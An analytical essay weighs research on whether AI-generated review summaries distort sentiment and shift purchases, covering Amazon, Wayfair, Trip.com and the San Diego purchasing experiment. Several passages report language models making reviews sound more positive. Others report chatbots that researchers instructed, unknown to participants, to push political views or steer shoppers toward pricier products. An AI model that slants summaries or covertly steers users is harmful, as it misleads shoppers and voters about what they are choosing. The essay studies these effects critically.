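Zhai and Ching first tested this on archived Amazon reviews. They counted a five-star review as fake if earlier research had identified the seller as buying reviews and other research had identified the reviewer as fake. The fake reviews averaged 61 words, compared with 45 for the others. They were more similar to one another and more positive even than genuine five-star reviews. The researchers then used a standard method to group reviews by theme, and 50% of the fake reviews fell into a group, compared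 with 42% of the genuine ones. If 30 of a product's 100 reviews were fake, this difference alone would raise the fake share of the reviews behind the summary only from 30% to about 34%.

The differences were larger with Amazon's own keywords. In September 2025 Zhai and Ching collected data on 16,921 products, including how many reviews mentioned each keyword. They also used grades from RateBud, a website that assesses the credibility of Amazon reviews. For products with suspicious grades, keyword mentions amounted to 74% of the number of reviews, compared with 40% for other products. The researchers treat this figure as the share of reviews used in the summary, but a review that mentions three keywords counts three times. RateBud considers the text of reviews when it assigns grades. If it marks products down for repetitive reviews, the grading method itself produces part of the difference.

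A second comparison, between products sold by Amazon itself and products from other sellers, avoids the problem with RateBud. Earlier research found that Amazon almost never buys fake reviews for its own listings. The figure was 33% for products sold by Amazon and 45% for the others. The difference disappeared among expensive products. Zhai and Ching had predicted this, because a seller who refunds each fake reviewer pays more when the product costs more. A difference caused by some general feature of products sold by Amazon should have persisted at higher prices.

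Zhai and Ching scored the tone of the summaries with GPT-4.1 and a smaller model specialised in reviews. They compared products on the same page of search results and took account of star ratings and product categories. The more likely a product was to have fake reviews, the more positive its summary was. This supports the second premise for products likely to have fake reviews, but it compares products with each other rather than summaries with reviews. Even if Amazon's summaries were on average slightly more negative than the reviews, a seller with many fake reviews could still have an undeserved advantage.

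A better language model would not necessarily reduce the bias. Zhai and Ching warn that making the present system more accurate would worsen it, because the system would get better at finding the themes that fake reviews share.

### Summaries that exaggerate complaints

Early reports about Amazon's summaries raised the opposite concern. Bloomberg examined dozens of the summaries in late 2023, a few months after Amazon introduced the feature. According to *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023), The Star's reprint of the Bloomberg story, some summaries exaggerated negative feedback. They were also inconsistent about criticism, which some highlighted and others left out.

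Bloomberg found, according to the business news site PYMNTS, that the summary for a board game with an average of 4.7 stars mentioned "mixed opinions on ease of use", although only 1% of reviews criticised it. A summary of more than 4,000 reviews of Apple's AirPods praised the sound and the battery, but also included the sentence "all customers who mentioned stability had a negative opinion about it". As Entrepreneur pointed out, this is ambiguous, because a shopper can't tell whether three customers complained about stability or three hundred.

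Summarising by theme could produce both results, because it can give a rare theme the same prominence as a frequent one. Suppose 3% of reviewers mention how easy a game is to learn, and a third of those find it hard. "Mixed opinions" would fairly describe their reviews. But in a three-sentence summary, the phrase takes up far more than 1% of the space, and a reader may assume that the problem is common.

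These examples can't establish how often Amazon's summaries lean negative, because journalists looking for misleading summaries don't choose them at random and the sellers who complained stood to gain from more favorable ones. Amazon told Bloomberg it had heard "very few concerns", according to Modern Distribution Management's *Amazon’s AI is Writing Misleading Product Reviews*. Still, the examples are evidence that AI summaries don't always make reviews more positive. Amazon has also had time to change its system since 2023, so the early complaints and Zhai and Ching's findings may describe different versions.

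### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured tone. Under VADER's usual cut-off, any text that scores at least 0.05 is positive. If an average hotel's reviews score 0.71 and its summary scores 0.94, both count as positive, and the San Diego formula would record no change. Labeling text only as positive, neutral or negative can therefore miss large increases in positive tone that a continuous score would detect.

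However, the labels don't account for the whole difference. If negative counts as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as +1, the preprint's breakdown gives an average change of +0.01 for GPT-3.5-turbo, −0.01 for Llama-3-8B, +0.02 for Llama-3.2-3B and −0.13 for Phi-3-mini. These numbers aren't equivalent to VADER scores, but they show no general rise comparable to 0.23.

The number of reviews behind each summary probably matters too. Guests may agree about what is good in a hotel, such as its location, but have different complaints, such as the lift, the noise or a mistake on the bill. A summary of common themes could leave out all of these complaints, even if a third of the guests complained about something. The San Diego models summarised one long review at a time, so a complaint did not have to recur in other reviews to be included. Condensing an enthusiastic review into a plain report would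 tend to mute the praise instead.

The comparison also involves different systems. The San Diego team used mostly small models, without a retailer's software around them. TripAdvisor and Amazon choose the model, the instructions and the reviews that go into a summary. A company might ask for a cheerful tone to encourage sales, or a balanced one to avoid returns and complaints. The published comparisons can't separate the effect of such choices from the model's own tendencies.

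These studies also don't establish the direction of bias in the strongest models of late 2026. Pastorino and Moosavi's comparison of news summaries doesn't show this either, because it did not separate favourable framing from unfavourable. Holtz's proposal to vary the models and the instructions would be a useful start for a direct test. Researchers could give several current models the same sets of good, mixed and bad reviews, and ask people to judge whether each summary was more or less favourable than its source. Reporting the results separately for each set would prevent muted praise for good products from cancelling out softened complaints about bad ones.

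## The purchasing experiment and what 32% means

The argument's third premise is that people who read a summary with a more positive tone than the original review choose the product more often than people who read the review itself. The San Diego team's experiment supports this premise well, because the difference was large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment is much weaker evidence about summaries in general, because the researchers picked summaries whose tone had improved. If only such summaries affect buyers, the average effect of reading a summary would be closer to one percentage point than to 32.

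### What the participants did

The experiment had 70 participants. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, the team recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants read about household products, decided whether to buy each one, and said how much they would pay for it. Some of the texts were customer reviews with a neutral or negative tone, and the others were summaries in which a language model had turned such a review positive. In the abstract, Alessa and colleagues refer to "the same product", which suggests that each product appeared with both kinds of text. If so, differences between the products can't explain the result.

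The accounts disagree about what participants were deciding. UC San Diego reports that participants said whether they would buy a product. ScienceBlog reports that they chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product, one of which had a positively changed summary. The researchers told their reviewer that participants "chose products" 84% or 52% of the time, which fits either version.

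The two percentages add up to 136%. If both came from choices between a product with a changed summary and one with an original review, they would add up to 100%. So if participants did choose between manufacturers, the percentages must come from separate sets of choices. In one set, a product would have had its changed summary, and in the other, the same product would have had its original review, each time against a rival. This design would be sensible and would reconcile the accounts, but none of them describes it in full.

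The meaning of the 52% depends on which question people were asked. If they answered yes or no, about half were willing to buy a product after reading a lukewarm or bad review. That is a high share, and it may show how easily people say yes when they aren't spending money. If they chose between two manufacturers, 52% is about what chance would produce, and it means only that people who read the original review chose the product about as often as its rival.

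Someone who has to pick one of two kettles can't decide to keep the old one, which also affects the conclusion. A flattering summary could move sales from one manufacturer to another without making anyone more likely to buy a kettle, so "more likely to buy" would mean "more likely to prefer this one". If both kettles had flattering summaries, the advantage might cancel out.

The comparison text is similarly uncertain. According to ScienceBlog, the other review in each pair "kept its original tone", which could describe either an unaltered review or a faithful summary. An unaltered review is more likely, because the abstract, the university's announcement and the researchers' reply all refer to original reviews. The product lists also differ. UC San Diego mentions headsets, headlamps and radios, while ScienceBlog mentions water filters, electric kettles and video doorbells. Both lists are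 only examples, so the experiment may have included all six.

The accounts don't specify whether each participant read both kinds of text or only one. Live Science reports that participants were assigned to read either reviews or summaries, which could mean that there were two separate groups or that the assignment varied by product.

### Points, percentages and people

Live Science gives the more exact figures of 83.7% for the summaries and 52.3% for the reviews. The same result looks quite different depending on how one expresses it:

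| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 83.7 − 52.3 | 31.4 percentage points |
| Relative rise in choosing the product | 31.4 ÷ 52.3 | 60% |
| Relative fall in not choosing it | 31.4 ÷ 47.7 | 66% |
| Ratio of the odds | (83.7 ÷ 16.3) ÷ (52.3 ÷ 47.7) | 4.7 |

The published figure of 32% seems to be a difference in percentage points, calculated by subtracting the rounded percentages (84 − 52). Taken literally, "32% more likely" would mean the share rose from 52.3% to about 69% (52.3 × 1.32). The actual share was almost 15 points higher. ScienceBlog avoided the problem by calling the gap "32 percentage points".

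The loose wording therefore understates how strongly these particular summaries affected these participants, even though the claim about summaries in general goes too far.

Another mistake is to treat a percentage of decisions as a percentage of people. MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* reported that 84% "of the people" who read the summaries said they would buy the product. The university's figure is 84% of cases, and each participant made several decisions. Everyone could have chosen the product about eight times out of ten, or 84% of people could have chosen it every time and the rest never. The overall percentage therefore can't show whether the summaries sometimes fail with everyone or always fail with some people.

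### How strong the statistical evidence is

In their reply to the reviewer, Alessa and colleagues reported a chi-squared value of 78 with one degree of freedom. A chi-squared value grows with the gap between the observed counts and the counts one would expect if the kind of text made no difference. One degree of freedom means that, once the totals are fixed, a single count in the two-by-two table determines the other three. For such a table, chance alone would produce a value above 10.8 less than once in a thousand experiments, so 78 is very high.

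The value also reveals roughly how many decisions the participants made. If the two kinds of text had equal numbers of decisions,

χ² = N × (p₁ − p₂)² / (4 × p × (1 − p)),

where N is the total number of decisions, p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and p is their average. Putting in 78, 0.837, 0.523 and 0.68 gives an N of about 690, or nearly ten decisions for each of the 70 people.

The exact number of decisions was probably 700. Many statistics programs apply a small correction to two-by-two tables, which reduces each gap between observed and expected counts by 0.5. Suppose people chose the product in 293 of 350 decisions after reading a summary and 183 of 350 after reading a review. The shares are then 83.7% and 52.3%, and the corrected chi-squared value is 78.0, which all match the published numbers. Other combinations could match, but ten decisions by each of 70 people is the simplest.

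The weakness of the test is that it treats the 700 decisions as if 700 different people had made them. One participant may say yes to nearly everything, and another may be hard to please. Ten answers from the same person therefore carry less information than one answer from each of ten people. A common correction divides the chi-squared value by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions. The correlation is 0 if a person's answers are no more alike than those of strangers, and 1 if each person always gives the same answer.

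The correlation in this experiment is unknown, but the result would probably hold at any plausible value. With a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7 and the corrected value is about 21, well above 10.8. Even with a correlation of 1, the value would be 7.8, and chance alone would produce a larger value in about one in 200 experiments. This calculation assumes that each participant read only one kind of text. If everyone read both, a person's general readiness to buy would affect both percentages and largely cancel out in the comparison.

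The correction matters more for the size of the effect. Treating all the decisions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 38 points. With a correlation of 0.3 and one kind of text per person, the interval widens to between 19 and 44. The experiment shows a substantial effect on these participants but doesn't measure it precisely.

The small number of products is another limitation. If the team used ten products, it tested at most a handful of reviews for each, and one unusually misleading summary could strongly affect the average. ScienceBlog reports that the effect appeared in nearly every product category, which is reassuring. If nine out of ten products moved in the same direction, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

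For the price, the researchers used a method that does allow for repeated answers. People offered 4.5% more for the same product after reading a changed summary, with a t value of 4.406 in a linear mixed-effects model. In its simplest form, such a model is

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁ × xᵢⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here yᵢⱼ is the price that person i offers for product j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the person read the changed summary and 0 otherwise. The model uses uᵢ to account for some people offering more than others for everything, vⱼ to account for some products attracting higher offers, and εᵢⱼ for the remaining variation. The effect of the changed summary is β₁. The t value is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, so a 4.5% effect implies a standard error of about one percentage point and a likely range from 2.5% to 6.5%. A version of the model for yes-or-no outcomes would have suited the buying decisions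 better than the chi-squared test.

The seemingly small effect on price is compatible with the large effect on choice if many participants were close to undecided. For a $40 kettle, 4.5% is $1.80, and making one kettle seem that much better may be enough to decide the choice when two seem almost equally good. The near-even split after the original reviews fits this explanation, particularly if people were choosing between manufacturers. If so, the large shift in choices depended partly on how evenly matched the products were, and the same summaries might have little effect on someone comparing a good kettle with a terrible one.

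Participants neither spent money nor received a product, so both outcomes are stated choices. In their reply, the researchers cited a book on contingent valuation, which means asking people in surveys what they would pay for something. Stated prices can show that one text makes a product sound more valuable than another does, but they may differ from what people would actually pay.

### Tone, length and the missing comparisons

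A changed summary differs from the original review in more than tone. It is also shorter and probably tidier, and it leaves out the anecdotes and digressions. If the researchers used the long reviews they described to their reviewers, which averaged roughly 1,600 words, reading five would take about half an hour, and many participants would have skimmed. Someone who skims a long, rambling review may hesitate to buy because they are still unsure about the product, even if the tone is favourable.

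A faithful summary of the same review would have separated these influences. Let R be the share of people who choose the product after reading the review, F the share after a faithful summary, and P the share after a positively changed summary. The total difference splits into two parts:

P − R = (P − F) + (F − R).

The difference of about 31 points combines the effect of the change in tone with the effect of reading a summary instead of a review. The experiment measured only the total. If a hypothetical 58% of people had chosen the product after reading a faithful summary, about 26 points would come from the tone and 6 from the format. If ScienceBlog's description means that the comparison text was a faithful summary, the whole difference would be due to tone, but the university's statement about original reviews would be wrong.

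Other research gives little reason to expect a large effect of format alone. In *AI–AI bias*, a study of whether language models favour text written by other language models, the models consistently preferred items described by a model to those described by a person. In preliminary tests, people's preferences were weaker and varied in direction. Those tests used descriptions rather than reviews, and the researchers called for a larger experiment with people. Still, a strong general preference for a model's prose would probably have produced a more consistent pattern.

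To isolate the effect of tone in an experiment from September 2026, reported in *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues rewrote Amazon's real summaries for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags by hand to reverse each judgement. The positive summary of the camera described the autofocus as fast, and the negative one described it as slow. The two versions covered the same features in the same order and at about the same length, so the main difference was the verdict. The researchers also varied the tone of the customer reviews separately, using four real reviews with either high or low ratings.

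The 278 participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They first saw the seller's description. They then read the summary followed by the reviews, or the reviews followed by the summary. After each step they rated how likely they were to buy, on a five-point scale. The statistical model that Wang and colleagues fitted to the answers implies these average changes after people read the summary:

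| Tone of summary | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +0.30 points | +0.21 points |
| Negative | −1.35 points | −0.56 points |

So tone affects stated buying intentions even when length and content stay the same. This supports the third premise and makes it unlikely that format explains the whole San Diego result. The change of 0.30 on a rating scale can't be converted into a percentage of purchases.

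Negative summaries had a much larger effect than positive ones, possibly in part because participants had just read the seller's description. It presumably made the product sound good, which left more room for their opinion to fall than to rise. San Diego's participants started from a neutral or negative review and had more room for improvement. But shoppers on Amazon also see the seller's description, so a summary that makes a good product sound bad may lose more sales there than one that makes a bad product sound good would gain.

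Wang and colleagues had predicted that people would follow AI summaries more than customer reviews, but they found no overall difference. When the two disagreed, participants followed the reviews more, and in the researchers' model the reviews influenced buying intentions roughly twice as much as the summary. The San Diego participants read either a summary or its source, so nobody who saw a misleading summary could check it. A shopper who also reads a few reviews might correct much of the false impression. Many shoppers probably don't, and the San Diego design is closer to how they shop.

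The San Diego experiment also lacked a group that saw no review or summary, which would have shown how many people choose the product anyway. Nor did it include a group that saw summaries more negative than the original reviews. Both are feasible. In an experiment with 2,004 people on AI summaries in search results, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed one group no summary and other groups summaries that stressed either the benefits or the harms of the same topic. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues divided visitors to an Asian car-selling website into seven groups. One saw no summary, and the others saw either a balanced or an only positive summary, with a label naming AI as the author, a label naming a human editor, or no label.

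### From selected summaries to all summaries

About 4% of the summaries by each of the first four models turned a neutral or negative review positive, so the experiment measured the effect of a fairly rare kind of summary.

Suppose that those 4% raise the chance of a purchase by 31.4 percentage points and that all other summaries have no effect. The average effect of reading a summary instead of the review is then

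0.04 × 31.4 + 0.96 × 0 = 1.3 percentage points.

A rise from, say, 52.3% to 53.6% would be a relative increase of about 2.5%. That is far below 32%, though it could still be worth a lot of money to a large shop.

This calculation is an illustration, and each of its assumptions could be wrong. The 4% comes from four older or smaller models and one set of electronics reviews. The 31.4 points may be too high for a typical upward shift, because the university described the chosen examples as "extreme framing changes". If the researchers used only complete reversals from negative to positive, the relevant share is 1.4% to 2.2%, depending on the model, and the average effect falls to between 0.4 and 0.7 points. The researchers also mentioned neutral reviews in their reply, so the experiment probably included both kinds of change, but the proportions are unclear.

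The assumption that all other summaries have no effect is the least realistic. The same models more often turned positive reviews neutral or negative. If each of those changes reduced purchases by 31.4 points, reading summaries would make people slightly less likely to buy on average, by about 1 point for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models and 6 points for Phi-3-mini. This estimate assumes that upward and downward shifts have equally strong effects. The results from Wang and colleagues suggest that downward shifts may have a stronger effect, which would lower the average further.

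Even with a small effect, faithful summaries could raise the average likelihood of buying more than the upward shifts do. If a summary that keeps the review's tone makes people two percentage points more likely to buy because it is easier to read, the 96% of summaries that keep the tone would add 1.9 points to the average, compared with 1.3 points from the upward shifts.

The average would also be misleadingly low for shoppers considering mediocre or bad products. If 13% of neutral and negative reviews became positive when summarized, as in the earlier GPT-3.5-turbo illustration, people who read summaries of those reviews would be about 4 percentage points more likely to buy.

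None of these calculations measures how the effect grows with the size of the change, because the experiment compared original reviews only with clearly changed summaries. A summary that turns "terrible battery" into "disappointing battery" might have a proportionally smaller effect, or it might have none because the change is too small to affect the overall verdict. The researchers agreed with their reviewer that measuring this relationship is important.

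Alessa also suggested, in UC San Diego's announcement, that the impact "could be much more extreme" in a high-stakes setting. The experiment did not test this, because the stakes were low for everyone. A misleading summary of a medical record could do far more harm than one of a radio review. But people making important decisions also have more reason to read the original, so the summary might influence them less, even if each mistake did more harm.

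### Whether it was the first such study

UC San Diego called the study the first to show that biases introduced by language models affect people's decisions and, "to the researchers' knowledge", the first to measure that impact. Live Science broadened the second claim, describing the study as the first to measure "the quantitative impact of AI influence on people". The broader claim is wrong, and the university's version is true only if read narrowly.

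The clearest counterexample is *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to discuss political questions with a chatbot. Without telling the participants, they instructed one version of the chatbot to favour liberal positions and another to favour conservative ones, and kept a third neutral. All three ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which the San Diego team also tested.

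In one task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They made a first allocation, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final one. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot reduced education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. These changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group. Like the purchases in the San Diego study, the budget was hypothetical.

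Fisher and colleagues did not claim to be the first either. They cited studies from 2022 and 2023 in which biased text from language models had influenced decisions in areas such as medical classification and hiring. Research on other kinds of AI has found similar effects. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, which the San Diego team cited in its preprint, reported that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves.

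Fisher and colleagues deliberately created the political bias, whereas the San Diego models changed the reviews without being told to. If "introduced by large language models" means that the bias arose from the model during an ordinary task, the political experiment is not a direct precedent. But it had already shown quantitatively that biased output from a language model can change decisions. The San Diego team added evidence that mistakes in ordinary summaries can also change them.

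A closer parallel came to wide attention only after the university's announcement. Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and two colleagues gave 1,912 people short accounts of two little-known events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's text, and others read a summary GPT-4o had written in response to a neutral request. The summaries were factually accurate, so any difference came from wording and emphasis. The researchers then asked participants' opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

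On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the chatbot's summaries 3.57. Karell called the effects modest. The study tested what a chatbot wrote in response to an ordinary request, without selecting the most slanted examples, and the difference was only a tenth of a point. It doesn't undermine the San Diego claim, because it appeared later and measured opinions about strikes rather than choices between kettles, which also means the sizes of the effects can't be compared directly. An equivalent test for shopping would give people an unselected sample of summaries, including faithful ones and those that make a product sound worse.

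## Whether AI summaries change real purchases

AI summaries probably do increase sales on shopping sites, though by far less than the San Diego figures suggest. In a test by the furniture retailer Wayfair, the share of visits that ended in a purchase rose by 0.5% when product pages included a summary. The reason for such increases is less clear. A summary can mislead people into buying, but it can also save them from reading hundreds of reviews or settle a doubt that was holding them back.

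### Stated choices, real stakes and live sales

Participants in the San Diego study said what they would choose, with no money at stake. This kind of experiment lets researchers closely control what people read, but it can't show how many people would act on their stated preferences.

In some experiments, participants spend a budget and keep what they don't spend, or have a chance of receiving the product they pick. This gives them a reason to choose carefully, although the researchers still set the task.

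Sales on a live platform come from customers who spend their own money on things they want. If the platform randomly chooses who sees a summary, any difference in purchases beyond chance must be due to the summary. But sales figures alone give little idea of why people bought or whether they were glad they did.

Live shops also add the summary to a page that already has reviews, a star rating and a price, whereas the San Diego participants read either a review or a summary in its place. On a live site, the summary may therefore contain little that is new to the shopper. In the experiment with rewritten Amazon summaries, Wang and colleagues found that when the summary and the reviews agreed, reading the summary left people's stated likelihood of buying unchanged in about 60% of cases. The effects on live sites are therefore probably smaller, even if the San Diego result is correct.

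### Experiments on live sites

Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), in *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, tested a summary feature on the travel site Trip.com and found that it increased hotel booking rates. Users also gave less of their attention to detailed reviews and looked at more hotels, so some may have booked because they found a hotel that suited them better. They preferred summaries that were objective, concise and easy to read, which suggests that they weren't drawn mainly by flattering descriptions. The abstract doesn't give the size of the increase, so the experiment supports the San Diego claim that summaries increase purchases, but not the 32% figure.

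In *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale*, Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Wayfair's product pages in a three-week experiment in March 2025 that covered 493,208 products. One version had only the usual customer reviews. The other also had a short AI summary and a list of the features customers mentioned most, and clicking on a feature showed the reviews that discussed it.

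Visits to the pages with summaries led to 0.3% more additions to the shopping cart and 0.5% more purchases. Companies normally report such results as relative changes. If 3% of visits had ended in a purchase without the summaries, a 0.5% increase would raise the share to 3.015%, or 15 more purchases per 100,000 visits. The corresponding relative increase in the San Diego experiment was 60%.

Even this small increase is uncertain. Boytsov and colleagues counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large up to 10% of the time, while most researchers use a 5% threshold. The clickable features could also explain some of the increase, because they help people find relevant reviews whether or not they read the summary. All the authors worked for Wayfair, which had an interest in a favorable result, although a company trying to exaggerate the benefit would probably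 have reported a larger increase.

The car-selling experiment by Choi and colleagues is the closest to a test of positive tone with real purchases. It ran from November 2024 to August 2025, and the average car cost about $62,000. The balanced summaries listed a car's strengths and weaknesses, and the positive-only ones left out the weaknesses. The 152,634 users bought cars at these rates:

| Summary and label | Users | Buyers | Share who bought |
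|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 21,153 | 60 | 0.28% |
| Balanced, no label | 21,722 | 70 | 0.32% |
| Positive-only, no label | 21,830 | 85 | 0.39% |
| Balanced, human label | 21,807 | 97 | 0.44% |
| Positive-only, human label | 21,824 | 110 | 0.50% |
| Balanced, AI label | 22,571 | 38 | 0.17% |
| Positive-only, AI label | 21,727 | 87 | 0.40% |

More people bought after seeing the positive-only summary than after seeing the balanced one, with every kind of label and with none. Without a label, the share who bought was 21% higher, but this difference amounts to 15 buyers, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about a quarter of the time. With the AI label, the share was more than twice as high, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Choi and colleagues suggest that people trusted the AI to have processed many reviews, so they took the weaknesses it listed more seriously.

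Holtz warned that comparing so many groups can produce false positives, and recommended a statistical model that separately estimates the effects of having a summary, its tone and its label. Pooling the groups is a crude version of this. Of the people who saw any balanced summary, 0.31% bought a car, compared with 0.43% of those who saw any positive-only summary. The second rate is 39% higher, but most of the difference comes from the groups with the AI label.

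These results give the argument's third premise some support outside the laboratory, because leaving out criticism seems to have increased real purchases, at least when the summary had an AI label. They are weaker evidence about ordinary AI summaries, because the researchers removed the criticism deliberately. This also made the summaries shorter, which could itself have affected purchases.

### Amazon sales before and after summaries

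In *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, Wang and Wang used Amazon's introduction of summaries in August 2023 as a natural experiment. They collected monthly data on 3,781 products from February 2023 to February 2024. About 40% received a summary, and the rest served as a comparison group.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in a group that received something new with the change over the same period in a group that did not. Subtracting one change from the other removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as Christmas shopping. In symbols,

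effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where T stands for products with summaries, C for products without them, and the numbers 1 and 2 for the periods before and after. Wang and Wang measured sales on a logarithmic scale and estimated an effect of 0.145, which corresponds to an increase in sales of about 16%.

The researchers checked the result in several ways. Sales in the two groups had followed similar paths before August 2023. When the researchers assigned summaries to products at random in their data 500 times, the estimated effects clustered around zero. Clicks on product pages did not change, which suggests that the extra sales came from visitors being more willing to buy rather than from more visitors.

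The estimate still has serious weaknesses. Amazon does not publish sales for individual products, so Wang and Wang inferred them from each product's sales rank. Amazon also chose which products received summaries. The researchers point out that sellers had no say, but Amazon may have favoured products that would have sold better anyway for reasons that only became apparent later.

Another problem is that competition between products can inflate the measured effect. Suppose two kettles each sell 100 a month. If one receives a summary and seven people choose it over the other as a result, sales become 107 and 93. The method then gives an effect of about 15%, even though the shop sells no more kettles than before. A ranking makes this worse, because one product can rise only if another falls. Wayfair avoided the problem by counting the share of visits that ended in any purchase, which may partly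 explain why its increase was about thirty times smaller.

### A 15-euro budget and a simulated shop

In a laboratory experiment they describe in ProMarket, an online publication on competition and markets, Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon. Participants kept whatever they did not spend, so a more expensive T-shirt left them with less money. One group used ordinary online search. Others had help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products.

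People who used a chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search. The effect was largest for the version that steered people, at more than one euro on average, or about 7% of the budget. The results for the unmodified chatbots are more relevant because those chatbots had not been told to increase spending. Zac and Gal found no meaningful difference in the products' Amazon ratings and concluded that people had paid more without getting better quality. But ratings are a rough measure of quality, since they may not reflect whether a shirt keeps its shape after twenty washes.

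The experiment tested how shopping advice from chatbots affected how much people spent. It did not test review summaries or whether people bought. The chatbots tended to recommend established brands, whereas Amazon's search favours best-sellers, so chatbot users and search users saw different products. A summary on a product page can't change which products people see in this way. The experiment does show that a chatbot can influence people who don't particularly trust it. Participants who used one reported less trust than those who used ordinary search, and found the task harder.

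A Princeton thesis had different results from the San Diego study. In *AI Summarization and Customer Decision-Making in E-Commerce*, Zhang (2026) asked participants to estimate product prices and make simulated purchasing decisions, with and without AI summaries of the reviews. The summaries did not significantly improve the accuracy of the price estimates or reduce the time people took. Participants who viewed AI negatively took longer with a summary, perhaps because they checked it. Those who viewed AI positively were significantly less likely to buy when they saw one.

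If summaries generally made people more eager to buy, those who liked AI should have been among the most affected. The thesis is weak evidence against this, because the purchases were simulated and the striking result comes from a subgroup. But a summary can also discourage someone from buying, for example by drawing attention to a fault buried in the reviews.

### How the San Diego gap compares with fake reviews

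The effect of fake reviews is a benchmark for how far misleading text can change a choice. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, had 10,000 people in the United Kingdom use a shopping site that resembled Amazon. Each participant chose headphones, a dashboard camera or a cordless vacuum cleaner from five products at the same price. Which?, the British consumer organisation that funded the research, had tested all the products and classed one in each category as a "Best Buy" and one as a "Don't Buy". Participants did not see these labels. They had a chance of receiving the product they chose, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

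With genuine reviews, 10.5% of people chose the Don't Buy product. The share rose to 16.3% when the researchers inflated its star rating, and to 23.1% when they also replaced its written reviews with glowing fake ones. The table compares these changes with the San Diego result. The odds are the share of people who choose the product divided by the share who don't.

| Change | Share before | Share after | Points | Relative rise | Ratio of the odds |
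|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake stars | 10.5% | 16.3% | 5.8 | 55% | 1.7 |
| Fake text added to fake stars | 16.3% | 23.1% | 6.8 | 42% | 1.5 |
| Fake stars and text together | 10.5% | 23.1% | 12.6 | 120% | 2.6 |
| San Diego summaries | 52.3% | 83.7% | 31.4 | 60% | 4.7 |

The San Diego gap is two and a half times as large as the combined effect of fake stars and text in percentage points, but only half as large as a relative increase. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the San Diego product started near 50% and the other near 10%. Comparing odds partly corrects for this. If the San Diego summaries had changed the odds only as much as the fake stars and text did, the share choosing the product would have risen from 52% to about 74%, rather than to 84%.

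By this measure, the San Diego summaries had a stronger effect than inflated stars combined with fake reviews adapted from real examples on Amazon. This doesn't mean that AI summaries are more dangerous. The British participants had something to lose and could compare five products, each with its own rating and reviews, and only those who opened the bad product's page saw the fake text. The San Diego participants had much less information and nothing at stake. The difference between the two results may roughly indicate how much the San Diego gap would shrink in a more realistic shop.

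Everyone in the British experiment had to choose a product, so it could not show whether fake reviews make people buy more.

The great strength of the study by Akesson and colleagues is that it measured harm to shoppers. In a separate survey, they gave 1,000 people full information about the products, including the Which? test scores, and asked how much they valued each one, using a method that rewards honest answers. On average, people valued the Best Buy headphones at £25.78 and the Don't Buy pair at £6.49, although both had a listed price of £25. The researchers used such valuations to estimate that fake stars and text together cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar spent. A banner with advice on spotting fake reviews reduced the harm by 44% on a version of the site that also endorsed the bad product.

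### Helping a buyer and biasing a buyer

A rise in sales does not reveal whether shoppers have gained or lost. Call a purchase good if the buyer would still want it after learning everything relevant about the product, and bad otherwise. A summary can lead to extra good purchases (G) and extra bad ones (B). It can also prevent bad purchases (A, for avoided) and good ones (L, for lost). The change in sales is then

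G + B − A − L.

Shoppers benefit from G and A and suffer from B and L. If a summary produces 20 more sales per thousand visitors, those could all be good purchases by people who would otherwise have given up on reading the reviews, or all bad purchases by people who never learned about a fault. A very helpful summary might even reduce sales, if it prevented more bad purchases than it produced good ones. Zhang's result could be an example, but the experiment did not establish whether the purchases people declined would have been bad.

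Saving effort plausibly explains at least part of the rise in sales. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Product Summaries on the Speed and Efficiency*, Li, Nie and colleagues found that AI summaries on two Chinese bargain-hunting platforms made people decide faster and hesitate less. Trip.com users' switch from reading reviews to looking at more hotels also fits this explanation. But people could also decide faster because a summary misled them.

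Wang and Wang's data fit less neatly with the idea that summaries mainly save reading, which would make them most helpful where there are the most reviews. The estimated effect was smallest for products that gained about 390 reviews a month, and almost as large for products with no new reviews as for those with the most. The researchers suggest that people with few reviews to read can easily check the summary against them, but did not test this or any other explanation for the increase in sales.

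At Wayfair, the summaries were mostly accurate. Before the experiment, trained evaluators compared 341 of them with the original reviews and found no errors in 285. Only five exaggerated or understated customers' overall opinion of the product. This low error rate alone doesn't rule out bias as the cause of the rise in purchases, because the rise was so small. If an exaggerated summary increased purchases by 60%, as in San Diego, three such summaries in 341 would be enough to produce an average rise of 0.5%, though an effect that large is unlikely on a page full of genuine reviews.

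### Returns, later satisfaction and poor products

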